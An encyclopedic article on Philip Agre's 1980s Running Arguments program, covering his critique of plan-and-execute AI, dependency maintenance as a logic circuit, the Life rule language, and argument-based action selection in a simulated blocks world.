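# Philip Agre's Running Arguments Program and Dependency Maintenance

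## Agre's objection to plans and the origin of the program

RA is a computer program that Philip Agre wrote in the mid-1980s, as a graduate student at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It controlled a simulated hand that stacked lettered blocks on a simulated table. At each tick of the simulation's clock, RA worked through its situation again and chose an action for that moment, instead of drawing up a list of moves in advance. Agre called this kind of reasoning a running argument, meaning a continually updated structure of proposals, objections and reasons about what to do now.

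Most AI research on action at the time assumed that an agent first makes a plan and then carries it out. Agre wrote RA as an experiment to find out whether an agent could act sensibly by deciding afresh at every moment. The difficulty is that reasoning takes time and the next moment comes soon. Agre's answer relied on the claim that almost everything people do in a day is something they have done before. An agent that stores the reasons behind its decisions, as RA did in the form of a logic circuit, can then reuse most of the reasoning it needs at each moment. *Experiments with running arguments* (Agre, 1997) summarizes his motives in three slogans: "It is best to know what you're doing", "You're continually redeciding what to do" and "All activity is mostly routine".

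Agre described the program at length twice. He called it the running argument system in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), and RA in his book *Computation and Human Experience* (1997).

### The Plan and its executive

The most influential early statement of the view Agre opposed was *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They rejected extreme behaviourism, the doctrine that behaviour consists of isolated responses to isolated stimuli, and proposed that mental structures organise behaviour. They called these structures Plans, capitalised to distinguish them from everyday plans. A Plan is "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations, and they thought it "essentially the same as a program for a computer". A Plan for the morning might consist of smaller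 Plans for dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each of which breaks down further until the steps correspond to single muscle movements. A Plan can begin as a rough sketch, as long as the details of each step are complete by the time it comes due.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram supposed that people mostly fetch ready-made Plans from memory, and they said little about how anyone makes a new one. AI researchers took over the idea but, as Agre recounts, did a great deal of work on constructing Plans and generally treated execution as a simple matter of running a program. In the resulting model, a clever planner reasons about the goal and produces the Plan. What Agre calls a "dumb executive" then performs the steps with little access to the reasoning behind them, even when the world departs from what the planner expected.

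The idea was hard to argue with, partly because the word "planning" had two meanings. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, an essay on his years in AI, Agre (1997) calls the word elastic, since it could mean a specific family of algorithms working on symbolic data structures or any order or purpose in people's behaviour. When he denied the technical theory, AI researchers thought he was denying that anything coherent determines what people do, which sounded to them like a return to behaviourism. The elasticity also weakens the case for Plans, because the examples Miller, Galanter and Pribram found throughout daily life don't support their theory if the term can describe any behaviour.

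### Two views of everyday activity

Agre set out his disagreement as three pairs of claims, first in the thesis and then, slightly reworded, in the book. In the first pair, the planning view is that a person's activity is organised the way it is because the person has constructed a representation of it and executed it. Agre holds that the organisation emerges from people's interactions with their surroundings, and that representations can influence what people do but do not mechanically determine it.

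Agre also disagrees with planning theorists about contingency, the way things keep turning out differently from what anyone expected. He considers it central, while they treat it as a marginal disturbance to activity that is fundamentally planned. In his view, people cope with contingency by improvising, by which he means continually redeciding what to do. They may think about the future as they do this, but they are always deciding what to do now.

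The last pair concerns the world. The planning view makes it "fundamentally hostile", meaning that a rational agent must try to anticipate difficulties, even exhaustively. Agre calls the world "fundamentally benign", meaning that culture and past experience support people well enough that, if they stay alert, they can ignore possible difficulties until they have a specific reason for concern. He does not mean that the world is safe. His main example in the thesis is his own morning walk to the subway through Boston's Chinatown, past delivery trucks, ice patches and loading docks. He walks down the street as though nothing were wrong, and crosses over when he spots someone coming with a handtruck. Agre grants that the strategy "sounds dangerous" and replies that cultures compensate for its lapses. The strategy depends on people being able to notice trouble in time, so the claim applies more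 to familiar, well-arranged places than to the world at large.

Agre argues that activity can be both improvised and routine. People don't have to repeat a stored sequence to do much the same thing every day. If their relationship to their surroundings stays stable, they will keep making much the same decisions, even though they make each one afresh.

None of this denies that people make plans. "People certainly use plans," Agre writes in both texts, and he adds that real plans are nothing like computer programs. Following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, he regards a plan as one resource among many that someone might consult in deciding what to do. His directions for the subway walk fit into a single sentence, and they leave out nearly everything. They do not mention that Essex Street has no sign at the corner where the walker must cross it, or that a fence forces a short detour, or that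 a parking lot offers a short cut. The walker sees these things on arrival. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, drew the general distinction: on the plan-as-program view, using a plan means executing a procedure, while on the plan-as-communication view it resembles following instructions in ordinary language. (David Chapman was a fellow student and Agre's closest collaborator.)

Miller, Galanter and Pribram allowed for sketchy Plans, so a defender of Plans could reply that the walker in the subway example fills in the missing steps along the way. But if the walker fills them in at the last moment, by looking around, that process determines most of what the walker does, and it is the process Agre wanted to study.

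Agre's explanation for why the planning view seems so natural comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. People notice problems more than routine, so they give problems far too large a part in the stories they tell about their lives, and then build theories on those stories. Agre admits that this may be a "just-so story" and that few people are aware of having committed themselves to a planning view.

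### Routines, machinery and dynamics

One of Agre's examples introduces most of the vocabulary for his alternative to plans. Many kitchens have a stack of bowls in a cupboard. People take a bowl, use it, and put it back on top. Over time the bowls that nobody uses sink to the bottom, even if nobody intends or notices it.

Agre calls a regularity of this kind a dynamic, meaning a pattern in the dealings between some sort of individual and some sort of world. Machinery is the physical device inside the agent, which has a more or less fixed configuration. The bowls' sinking depends a little on machinery, since somebody has to put bowls back reliably, but it depends just as much on gravity and on the fact that bowls stack. A dynamic only describes a pattern and is neither its cause nor a structure in anybody's head.

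A routine is a dynamic that belongs to a particular person. Agre defines it as "a frequently repeated pattern of interaction between an agent and the world". The sinking of bowls is a dynamic that can occur in any kitchen, whereas the way one person makes coffee in one kitchen is that person's routine. People can have routines without deciding to be consistent. A driver may weave down a street along the same line every morning just to protect the car's suspension, because the potholes are always in the same places.

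These terms support a rule Agre called machinery parsimony, which is to suppose the simplest machinery consistent with the dynamics one understands. A theorist who noticed only that the favourite bowls are always on top might suppose that the owner keeps a mental list of bowls ranked by use. The list is unnecessary once the theorist sees that the owner puts bowls back on top of the stack after using them.

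The mental list is an instance of what Agre called mentalism, the habit of explaining action by processes inside the mind. He summarized it as "put it in the head". If agents must think about the world, mentalism gives them an internal model of it, and if there are many possibilities, it gives them an internal search process. He observed that AI had taken many of its technical terms from things outside the head, such as a person's search of a messy workbench or a list on paper. He called the alternative interactionism. It explains action by the interplay of agent and surroundings, and its metaphors come from conversation, participation and improvisation.

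Agre did not think he could refute mentalism, because he regarded it as a way of talking and not as a theory. He also acknowledged that his own approach was weakest in the areas that psychologists and AI researchers usually considered central. The bowls are an easy case because the stack holds the information that a mental list would otherwise have to hold, and they do not show how far the method extends. Agre therefore limited the thesis to solitary activity by adults in a steady state and gave no account of learning.

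### Critical technical practice

Some critics of AI already held similar views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1972 that AI's methods presupposed a mistaken philosophy. According to Agre, AI researchers mostly found such arguments incomprehensible, and their standard answer was to ask critics for a program that worked better. Agre thought this demand was unfair because it required critics to express their disagreement in the technical language they were disputing. He still believed that building things was a real way to find things out.

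Agre's compromise was critical technical practice, which is technical work that routinely examines its own assumptions and treats recurring technical trouble as evidence about them. He explains the procedure in *Dependency maintenance*, the chapter that begins the book's account of RA, before he describes any machinery. A designer cannot discard the inherited methods and start again, because they reinforce one another and work largely as unnoticed habits. The designer therefore applies the most familiar methods to a new purpose and expects a "world of difficulties". The value comes from then treating the difficulties as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a demonstration that the conventional methods lead to absurd results, and asking which assumption is responsible.

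The method risks reading philosophical meaning into ordinary bugs. Agre accepts that some difficulties are superficial and transient. To judge other people's projects, he proposes first working out what practical trouble a mistaken assumption ought to cause, then looking for that trouble in the technical work. He did not follow this order with RA. By his own account, he understood the program's deeper confusions only a few years later, though he was already presenting its troubles as instructive in 1988, when he wrote that Part B of the thesis "succeeds if it reproduces half the confusion I felt then". His lessons from RA are therefore better read as a later diagnosis than as a confirmed prediction. Agre asked readers to take the book's technical exercises as case studies, in the past tense.

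### From a cartoon wolf to a thesis and a book

The program began as part of a cartoon system. In 1983, while working with Ann Marion and Jim Davis on an animation project at Atari Research, Agre wrote a simple first version of what became RA. Its rule language, called Life, let a user state the laws of a cartoon world as if-then rules, set up some characters and turn the system on. The team first wanted to animate Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, but they never completed the system. Agre found that a simulated world does not naturally produce stories. The shepherds tended their flocks, wolves crept in, the townspeople chased them off and went to the pub, and the next day the same things happened again. The hardest rules to write were the ones that made a particular day different.

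That repetition suited the software, which Agre had designed on the assumption that most applications of a rule have happened before. Life had simulated a whole world, but Agre then made it the decision-making part of a single agent, which had simulated senses and movements and acted in a separate simulated world. The work went through four major revisions and took him until mid-1985.

Agre's theory was changing over the same period. For a couple of years he filled notebooks with episodes from his own days, such as washing dishes and taking out the rubbish. In *The Structures of Everyday Life* (1985), a working paper based on a talk of November 1984, he already insisted that "A routine is not a plan". In one example, a person vacuuming a dining room moves each chair on reaching it, and only gradually notices the pattern that has formed. But much of the theory in that paper concerned mental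 models and how people build them, and he still recommended introspection as a source of evidence. In *Routines*, an MIT memo of May 1985, Agre reported that he was implementing the theory with running arguments. He also wrote that as people form better models of their own routines, a routine approaches a classical plan "in the theoretical limit". By 1988 he had dropped this connection to plans and defined a routine purely as a description of what happens.

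Agre thus developed RA before he had fully worked out the position it later illustrated. He said so in the thesis, where he described the program as no substantial departure from conventional AI practice and dated the understanding behind it to mid-1985. Chapman wrote a second program, Pengi, which played a video game and embodied the more radical ideas of Part C.

Agre submitted the thesis in October 1988. Chapters 6 to 10 of the 1997 book revise its Part B, and Agre kept the order of topics and many of the section titles:

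| Thesis, Part B (1988) | Book (1997) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| B2, Dependency maintenance | 6, Dependency maintenance | Recording the reasons behind decisions |
| B3, The initial implementation | 7, Rule system | The Life language |
| B4, Running arguments | 8, Planning and improvisation; 9, Running arguments | The case against executing Plans; deciding by argument |
| B5, Experiments with running arguments | 10, Experiments with running arguments | RA at work in the blocks world |

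Chapter 8 has the most new historical material. In it, Agre traces planning research from a 1951 paper on serial order by the psychologist Karl Lashley to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described in 1972. He introduces RA only at the end of chapter 9.

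## Dependency maintenance: storing the reasons behind a decision

RA stored the reasons for each conclusion it drew, and the conclusion came back automatically when those reasons held again. Agre calls this technique dependency maintenance, and it allowed RA to reconsider its situation at every tick. He justified it by assuming that new thinking is hard and that a thought that has been useful once is likely to be useful again.

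In the thesis, Agre explains the technique through what he calls cartoon examples. In the book, he discusses routines before he introduces the mechanism. Unlike the thesis, the book has no separate section for objections.

### Propositions, justifications and gates

A proposition is a statement that the system stores. At any moment it is either IN, meaning there is reason to believe it, or OUT, meaning there is none. An OUT proposition may still be true.

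New reasoning comes from a part of the system that Agre calls the source. The source supplies a conclusion with positive and negative reasons, all of which are propositions. The dependency system then stores a justification, a permanent record that makes the conclusion IN as long as every positive reason is IN and every negative reason is OUT. A conclusion can have several justifications, and it is IN if any one of them holds.

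Agre calls the collection of propositions and justifications the dependency network. A proposition with no justification is a premise. Some premises are always IN, and others are inputs, whose values come from a sensor. Outputs, at the far end of the network, are propositions that directly drive commands to the motor system.

The network works as a combinational logic circuit, meaning that its outputs depend only on its present inputs. IN corresponds to 1 and OUT to 0. A justification with only positive reasons is an AND gate. For example, the inputs "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" produce the output "Socrates is mortal". A justification with negative reasons is an AND-NOT gate, which inverts those inputs. When a conclusion has several justifications, an OR gate combines their outputs.

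The circuit has no access to what the propositions mean. If the source declared that Plato is immortal because Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, the network would store that too. The quality of the reasoning therefore depends entirely on the source.

Agre's main example is Thomas, an imaginary office worker in Boston, who starts with three justifications about the time of day:

| Conclusion | Positive reasons | Negative reasons |
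|---|---|---|
| Daytime | At work | Nighttime |
| Daytime | Outdoors, bright | None |
| Nighttime | Outdoors, dark | None |

In logical notation, daytime = (at work AND NOT nighttime) OR (outdoors AND bright). The first justification is a default, so Thomas assumes it is day while he is at work and has no evidence of night. When he leaves at five o'clock on a winter evening, "at work" goes OUT, and "outdoors" and "dark" are IN. As a result, "nighttime" comes IN and "daytime" goes OUT.

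The default fails from about half past four, when it is already dark outside and Thomas is still at his desk. One afternoon he looks out of the window towards the parking lot and is startled to see only blackness. The source adds a justification that if he is looking out of the window and it is dark, it is nighttime. The new gate is permanent, so the next time he looks out at a dark parking lot he will immediately conclude that it is nighttime.

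Correcting some errors requires adding an exception to an old justification. For example, it is dark by day during a solar eclipse and bright at night in a floodlit baseball stadium, but nobody could list every such exception in advance. Agre therefore lets the source add negative reasons to existing justifications, an operation he calls intervention.

### Why Agre excluded circles

When a premise changes, the change spreads through the gates until the network settles, so that every conclusion that is IN has a justification that currently holds. Settling is easy if no proposition supports itself, directly or through others. Each gate then depends only on its own inputs, and the circuit always reaches exactly one answer. On suitably parallel hardware, settling takes time proportional to the network's depth, the length of its longest chain of gates, so a network with a million gates can settle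 as quickly as a small one of the same depth.

Circles remove these guarantees. If Thomas is at home whenever he is not at work, and at work whenever he is not at home, the network has two equally good answers. If A is IN whenever B is IN, and B is IN whenever A is OUT, there is no answer. A circle can also keep a belief IN after its evidence has gone. Agre's example is the 1986 World Series, in which the Boston Red Sox won three games and lost four to the New York Mets. A network might derive any one of wins, losses and games played from the other two. If the Mets miss the next Series, the original reason for "four losses" disappears. But "four losses" stays IN because "three wins" and "seven games" support it, even though "seven games" depends on "four losses".

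Settling a circular network correctly is NP-complete, a result that Agre credits to David McAllester, so no efficient general method is known. Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, draws on a result that if all the reasons are positive, an algorithm can find a satisfying set of values in time proportional to the size of the problem. The hard cases require both negative reasons and circles. Agre needed negative reasons for defaults and exceptions, so he excluded circles. He does not prove that networks without circles are enough for everyday reasoning, and says only that he has always found them so.

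### Truth maintenance before RA

Agre credits the invention of dependency maintenance to Patrick Hayes and, independently and a little later, to Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman. He describes most of his thesis chapter on it as commonplace among AI researchers. Hayes's *A Representation for Robot Plans* (1975) described a program that planned journeys on a large public transport system. The program represented each plan in a way that preserved the structure of the process that had produced it, which made the plan easier to change when something unforeseen caused it to fail.

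*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that stored a justification with every fact it deduced, listing the earlier facts and the rule it had used. A user could read the justifications to see how the program had reached a result. When its analysis failed, the program also used them to reduce the possibilities it still had to search. Jon Doyle then separated this bookkeeping from any particular application and produced the first general truth maintenance system in the late 1970s.

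Reusing old reasoning was also a familiar idea. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) lists caching first among the roles of a truth maintenance system: the system stores every inference ever made so that a program need not repeat any of them. De Kleer's version also found every minimal set of assumptions that would support each conclusion, and Provan showed that the computation this requires is almost always exponential in the number of assumptions. RA tracked only what was currently IN, which is all an agent needs to choose its next action.

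In the chapter, Agre claimed novelty only for applying the technique to routines. Earlier researchers had mostly used stored reasons to guide the search for a solution to a problem. Agre wanted to know what happens if an agent keeps accumulating them throughout its daily life.

### Fewer reasons than causes

After his surprise at the window, Thomas asks someone, or consults an almanac, and arrives at a more general justification, that if it is winter and late afternoon, it is nighttime. That Saturday he is at home, pulling on his sweats for a run before supper. He already has a justification for wearing his nighttime running gear at night, but previously he would not have realised it was night until he was out on the road. Now "winter" and "late afternoon" are both IN, so "nighttime" comes IN too, and he puts on the nighttime gear before he leaves.

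Agre sums this up in the slogan "There are fewer reasons than causes". Thomas's discovery had many causes, including tiredness, thirst and a glance out of the window. The network stored only the two reasons the conclusion depended on. Since neither involves the office or the beer, the conclusion applies equally well at home. Agre calls this reuse of old reasoning in a new situation "transfer".

Agre contrasts storing the reasons behind a decision with saving a snapshot of one's entire state of mind. Someone who learned to flip a pancake on a camping trip could reuse the snapshot only if they were on another camping trip or hallucinated one. A justification includes the pancake, the spatula and the movement of the wrist, but not the smell of pine or the mosquito bites.

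Transfer gives much of the effect of generalisation without any procedure for generalising. Other AI programs of the time took an explanation that had worked in one case and rewrote it in more general terms, by searching, substituting variables and consulting hierarchies of categories. Agre agrees that these methods are more powerful, especially where badly chosen representations prevent simple transfer, but points out that they often lead to searches that are hard to control. He says he cannot yet tell whether everyday life needs the extra power.

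Transfer also depends on the source choosing its reasons well. If Thomas's source had included "at work" among the reasons it was night, the justification would have been useless on Saturday. If it had left out "winter", Thomas would have dressed for darkness on bright summer afternoons.

### How routines change

Agre uses the network to sketch how routines change, though the thesis has no full theory of learning. Suppose a person meets a slightly different situation on Tuesday than on Monday and decides on a different action. The network stores the decision with its reasons, so the person makes the same decision whenever those reasons hold. The change lasts until a later one reverses or replaces it. The person doesn't need to adopt a new policy, revise a plan or compare the two days.

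Steps also tend to move earlier in a repeated task, an effect Agre calls backward transfer. Suppose someone notices something useful thirty seconds into a one-minute routine. The causes of the observation came together only then, but the reasons for it may already have been present after fifteen seconds. If so, the next time the person will reach the conclusion fifteen seconds into the routine.

Agre noticed this while alphabetising a stack of records by artist. He would take a record from the unsorted stack with his left hand, hold open the correct place in the sorted stack with his right hand, and slip the record in. At first he looked at each new record until he had picked it up. After a while, without ever deciding to, he began reading the next artist's name as soon as he had finished with the previous record. By the time he lifted the new one, he was already using his eyes to guide his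 right hand to the correct place.

In another of Agre's stories, the effect moved a step so far forward that he took it before he knew it was needed. He was repeatedly compiling a long program that contained errors, and the only way he knew to reach a faulty line was to go to the top of the file and count down. After several rounds, he was going to the top before the compiler had reported anything. Then the program compiled without errors and, he writes, "half of me had to skid to a confused halt".

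These stories fit the model but do little to confirm it. Any theory in which practice makes people anticipate the next step would predict the same drift, and Agre warns in the thesis that his stories "are not scientific data".

### The Life rules

In RA the source is a set of rules in the Life language. There are two kinds:

- **IF rules:** so long as a pattern is IN, their consequences are IN.
- **UNLESS rules:** so long as nothing that matches the pattern is IN, their consequences are IN.

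Life differs from production systems, a common kind of rule-based program in which a rule is a command to do something when a condition arises. A Life conclusion holds only so long as it has support, then goes OUT again. Life also fires every rule that can fire and has no mechanism for choosing among them.

Agre explains the rules with the cartoon about the boy who cried wolf. One rule is that the shepherd rings the warning bells if the shepherd sees the wolf. When the wolf first appears on Monday, the rule fires: RA matches the sighting against the rule, builds the new proposition that the shepherd rings the bells, and stores a justification with two reasons, the rule and the sighting. When the wolf leaves, the sighting goes OUT and so does the ringing. When the wolf returns on Tuesday, the rule does not fire again. The sighting comes IN, the signal passes through the gate built on Monday,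 and the bells ring. RA therefore speeds up as more of the common situations have occurred at least once.

A rule can also contain variables, as in "whoever sees the wolf rings warning bells". The network has no variables, so each person needs a separate gate. If forty people see the wolf, the rule fires forty times. If ten of them then lose sight of it, those ten stop ringing and the other thirty continue. An UNLESS rule, such as "so long as nobody rings warning bells, the wolf sneaks toward the sheep", creates a single AND-NOT gate and adds an inverted input for each new person who rings.

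For this to save time, RA must find out quickly whether any rule still needs to fire. Each rule keeps a list of the facts on which it has already fired. RA also arranges its propositions by generality, so that "anyone sees the wolf" stands above "the shepherd sees the wolf". The first time a fact comes IN, RA searches upward from it for the patterns of all the rules the fact could trigger. It stores the results and does not repeat the search. In a large run the structure held about five thousand propositions, and crowding at some points could slow RA by a factor of ten. Agre considered this a practical nuisance with no bearing on his theory, since he regarded the rules as a convenient way to specify a circuit and did not believe that people have rule systems in their heads.

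The stored reasons also help with debugging. In one example, a sheep owner called Katya hears the bells and runs to the meadow, although she believes that the shepherd is a liar. RA can show the programmer only the facts and rules that led to this conclusion. Once the programmer has replaced the faulty rule, RA recomputes only what depended on it. But Agre allows no process in the agent itself to read through the network, for instance to count its gates or trace what supports a belief, because he means the network to be a circuit and not a data structure.

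### From perception to action

RA's network and rules make up what Agre calls the central system. Around it is a periphery, which stands in for the senses and muscles, and beyond that a simulated world. The thesis gives the cycle as follows:

1. The simulated world updates itself.
2. The periphery works out new values for the perceptual inputs.
3. It compares them with the old values. Any input that has just come IN becomes a premise, and any that has just gone OUT stops being one.
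4. Values pass through the network and rules fire until both have settled.
5. The periphery reads the outputs, which are the motor commands.
6. The periphery and the world together determine the physical effects of the commands and whether each action succeeded, which RA can then perceive.
7. The world updates itself again, and the cycle repeats.

The first few cycles are slow because many rules are firing for the first time. Later, the inputs often do not change, and when they do, the changes usually pass through existing gates without any rule firing. However, the world does not advance until RA has settled, so slow reasoning never puts the agent at a disadvantage. The cycle can show how much new reasoning a task requires, but it does not test whether RA could keep up with a world that changed while it was reasoning.

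### The source, storage and sameness

The biggest gap in the account is that it doesn't explain the source. Agre writes that for the time being it "works by magic", and in RA it consists of rules that he wrote himself. A critic could say that the source is a homunculus, a little person in the head who does all the thinking that the theory was supposed to explain. Agre replies that a source need only supply a small addition to the circuit in some novel situations, and that research on how people learn from one another will make it look less mysterious. He leaves that research to others. He tried to write general rules that captured the "real reasons" behind the wolf story, but gave up when he was "long past a hundred rules and diverging rapidly", which suggests how much work is involved.

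The reply depends on people seldom needing new thoughts. Agre suggests that five new thoughts a second might be acceptable but five hundred would not. Even five a second would add 288,000 justifications in a sixteen-hour day, and he describes a large network as having thousands of propositions, or perhaps hundreds of thousands. If the model is right, the true rate must be far lower than five a second.

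Agre responds to the objection that a head which records every new thought will overflow. He says the number of new thoughts depends on how the agent represents things and how routine its life is, and that if a person's life is largely routine, their head must have room for all the skills that life requires. He also rejects the idea that people discard thoughts they no longer need, because nobody can prove that a situation will never come up again. He thinks people probably forget things because nothing reminds them, and doubts that they lose any memories except through brain damage. He concedes that the return of long-forgotten memories doesn't prove that everything is still there, but asks, "why insist on the opposite?" This shifts the burden of proof, but he gives no evidence of his own.

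Agre counts two situations as the same if they share the recorded reasons, whatever else differs. This is his answer to others who object that a justification applies only in the situation that produced it. The standard is loose if the propositions leave out irrelevant detail, but uselessly strict if every belief carries a timestamp, such as "Mary loves John 01:32:16 11/21/86", because the agent would then rapidly store new justifications and never reuse them. Names of particular things can cause similar trouble, since a gate for one person or block can't be used for another. This became a serious problem for RA in the blocks world.

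All these replies rest on the claim that almost everything people do is something they have done before, when described in a way that lets old reasons apply. Agre supports this claim with stories from his own daily life, but does not count how often people meet something new. He says in the thesis that whether dependencies are enough to explain learning from experience is "the last question to answer", because answering it requires an account of everyday activity as a whole and of how people develop over their lives.

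## Running arguments: deciding afresh at every moment

In the thesis, Agre defines a running argument as "a continually incrementally updated hierarchical argument about what to do now". It is hierarchical because it connects the current action to larger goals. For example, a person may reach for a door handle to open the refrigerator, get the milk and make breakfast. Agre reaches the idea by starting with a planner and an executive, then shortening the interval between Plans until planning and execution merge.

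### From planning to improvisation

An executive has no access to the reasons for the steps it carries out, but it should stop whenever the next step no longer makes sense. Agre argues that recognising when to stop takes about as much intelligence as planning does. Some planning systems of the time used execution monitoring, in which the executive checked for actions that had failed or no longer applied and returned control to the planner when it found one.

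Such checks cover only some of the reasons for changing course. Agre once went upstairs to see someone who was looking for him, and he also wanted to use the bathroom opposite her office. He went to her office first to avoid missing her, found her on the phone, and went to the bathroom instead. A designer could add "having to wait" to the executive's reasons for stopping, but would also have to encode that people on the phone usually can't talk to visitors and that an emergency might justify an interruption. Agre and Chapman add that some foolish actions, such as putting trousers on over shoes, violate no precondition. They consider opportunities even harder to test for, such as a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen when someone is going into the kitchen for one.

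As the list of checks grows, the executive needs more of the planner's knowledge and returns control to the planner more often, so the agent alternates between planning and acting at ever shorter intervals. Agre imagines ten, a hundred or a thousand rounds a second. As the interval goes to zero, the agent keeps its reasoning up to date and performs whatever action that reasoning currently supports, without a finished Plan to carry out.

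*Running arguments* (Agre, 1997) starts from a suggestion by the designers of STRIPS that an agent alternate rapidly between constructing and executing plans. Agre calls this the *reductio ad absurdum* of the planning view, because "planning" and "execution" then become "fancy names" for thinking and doing. Doyle had already rejected the two-phase model in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), arguing that no planner can foresee every way a step might fail.

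A designer could accept most of this reasoning without having the system decide afresh at every moment. Agre concedes that planning about ten times a second would handle cases like the one in Oxford. But he argues that "planning" would then be an obscure word for thinking in general, and would conflate using ideas about the future with working out what makes sense now. He believes people do far more of the latter. As evidence, he lists twenty things that are rarely worth predicting because a person can just look, such as how the spatula will be tangled in the kitchen drawer. The list makes his claim plausible for kitchens but doesn't measure how much people look ahead.

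### Keeping the reasons for a goal

Constant replanning takes a lot of computation. A conventional planner can execute a Plan for a long time before computing another, and STRIPS reduced the computation further by generalising finished plans and storing them for reuse. An agent that decides afresh at every moment has no such long period of execution, so Agre stored the reasoning instead of the plans.

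RA's rules filled perhaps forty pages of code, and running them all from scratch would have taken about five minutes. Agre thought RA should issue new commands about ten times a second, so running every rule each time would have been about 3,000 times too slow. But successive decisions are usually almost identical. A cook who mislays a spoon still has the same ingredients and an hour of cooking left, and only the reasoning that involves the spoon has to change. The network repeats the rest without firing any rules. Agre's target was about five rule firings per cycle.

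Stored reasons also let an agent drop a goal at the right time. Suppose someone is raising an arm towards the refrigerator door and notices the milk on the kitchen shelf. Fetching the milk is no longer a reason to open the refrigerator. If there is no other reason to open it, that goal goes OUT, and so do the goals of reaching for the handle and raising the arm. The goals of making breakfast and fetching the milk remain IN, and they can now support walking to the shelf. An executive would need a special check to make this change, but it happens automatically in the network, provided that the source recorded the right reasons for opening the refrigerator.

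### Proposals and objections

RA chooses actions by a method derived from Doyle's model of deliberation, the kind of thought people give to difficult decisions. Doyle treats reasoning as a form of action, so a program can argue about its own reasons as well as about what to do. In his example, a robot called Robbie is opening a door as a woman approaches. His first reason for holding it is chivalry. He then reflects that she may find chivalry insulting, which defeats that reason but doesn't count against holding the door. Finally, he thinks of ordinary politeness, finds no objection to it, and holds the door.

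Technically, Doyle made every reason valid by default, so long as nothing had defeated it. The defeating reason was valid on the same terms, and another reason could defeat it in turn. Agre applied the same pattern to actions. RA's central rule is that it takes any proposed action unless it has accepted an objection to that action. In the Life language, where a question mark introduces a variable, the rule is:

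```
(if (propose ?action)
    (unless (take (object ?action ?reason))
            (take ?action)))
```

Objecting to something for a stated reason is itself a proposed action, so the same three lines also handle objections, and objections to objections, to any depth.

In the thesis's main example, a rule proposes moving the hand left. The central rule fires and builds an AND-NOT gate that has no inverted inputs yet. "Take: move the hand left" comes IN, and because it is IN at the end of the cycle, the motor system moves the hand.

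Suppose another rule proposes the objection that the hand would bump into the tower. The central rule fires again, with the objection as the proposed action. Nothing opposes the objection, so RA accepts it. The objection becomes an inverted input to the first gate, so "move the hand left" goes OUT and the hand stops.

A further rule could object to the objection, for instance because the hand is high enough to clear the tower. RA then accepts the new objection, the old one goes OUT, and the hand can move left again. The three stages are as follows:

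| What the rules have proposed | Objection to the objection | Objection to moving left | Move the hand left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move alone | OUT | OUT | IN |
| The move and one objection | OUT | IN | OUT |
| The move, the objection and a reply to it | IN | OUT | IN |

Each decision lasts only one cycle, so RA must propose and accept a movement again on every cycle until the movement ends. After the first time, it does this using the existing gates.

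Agre uses "argument" as a metaphor for this style of programming, not as a model of quarrels or philosophical disputes, and he does not define it formally. The rule system treats proposals and objections like any other propositions. The programmer writes them in a certain form by convention.

### Why actions happen by default

Doyle describes a central decision-making procedure that collects the options, applies the relevant principles one at a time, and reflects after each on whether to decide, delay, give up or continue. The version he adopts chooses an option with a valid reason for it and none against it. Agre considered this too centralised. In RA, any rule can make a proposal and the burden of proof falls on objectors, so RA would jump off a cliff if one rule proposed it and none objected.

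The schemes also differed greatly in speed. Doyle had no complete working program when he submitted his thesis. He guessed that his methods might need a hundred times the storage of conventional programs, and reported that experimental programs had used a quarter of an hour of processor time on trivial problems. In RA, the finished argument became part of a circuit, so RA could repeat it many times a second.

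Acting by default allows a programmer to add rules piecemeal. A rule can cover the ordinary case without guaranteeing that its proposal is the best one, and the programmer can deal with exceptions later by writing rules that object. For example, when the hand is resting on two blocks and RA has proposed grasping one of them, one rule recommends centring the hand on that block first, to avoid grabbing the other by accident. A second rule objects if something else is sitting on the block, because centring the hand would push it off. If no rule replies to this objection, RA grasps the block without centring the hand first.

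Agre let friends watch RA and tried to turn their complaints into new rules. Over several months he accumulated dozens of arguments about the blocks world, though RA remained poor at getting around obstacles and working in tight spaces. The method suits a simulation in which mistakes do no harm, but where a first mistake could be serious, somebody would have to supply the important objections in advance.

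### Scattered arguments

RA can't always compare arguments produced by rules that were written separately. In Agre's example, two actions, A and B, conflict. One rule produces an argument against A that doesn't mention B, another produces an argument for B that doesn't mention A, and a third produces an argument for choosing A over B. Because these arguments take different forms, further rules must translate them into reasons for and against the same proposal before RA can weigh them.

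Agre tried to write general rules for this and came to see the attempt as quixotic. The rules became "baroque", and because they were symmetrical, RA tended to argue the same question in two, four or sixteen equivalent ways. "In practice this is all nonsense," he writes. A programmer who adds a rule still has to know which other rules it might interact with and follow conventions about where to attach arguments.

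The central rule works well when one proposal meets a clear objection, but it cannot decide between two reasonable proposals. Agre leaves it to the programmer to prevent deadlocks and conflicting actions, which substantially limits the claim that rules can be added piecemeal. If taking action A were grounds for objecting to action B, and taking B were grounds for objecting to A, the network would contain a circle of the kind he had excluded.

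Agre compares his scheme with universal subgoaling in Soar, a general problem-solving program by John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell. When Soar can't decide how to proceed, it makes the decision itself a new goal and searches for a solution. It can do this for any decision, including those that arise during the search, and it stores summaries of its solutions for reuse. RA can likewise argue about any step in an argument. But Soar has this ability built into its architecture, whereas RA has only a programming convention, and Agre calls universal subgoaling "a much better worked out idea". He has reservations about Soar's stack of goals, which it considers one at a time, because he doubts that every activity aims at a single goal, but he offers no serious alternative.

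### The sense in which RA does without plans

RA's rules implement a simple planner that breaks a goal into subgoals, checks preconditions and looks ahead. To put one block on another, for example, it derives that the hand must first move onto the block and then grasp it. But Agre removed the finished Plan and the separate executive that carries it out. RA effectively repeats the whole planning process on every cycle and uses the result only to choose its next action.

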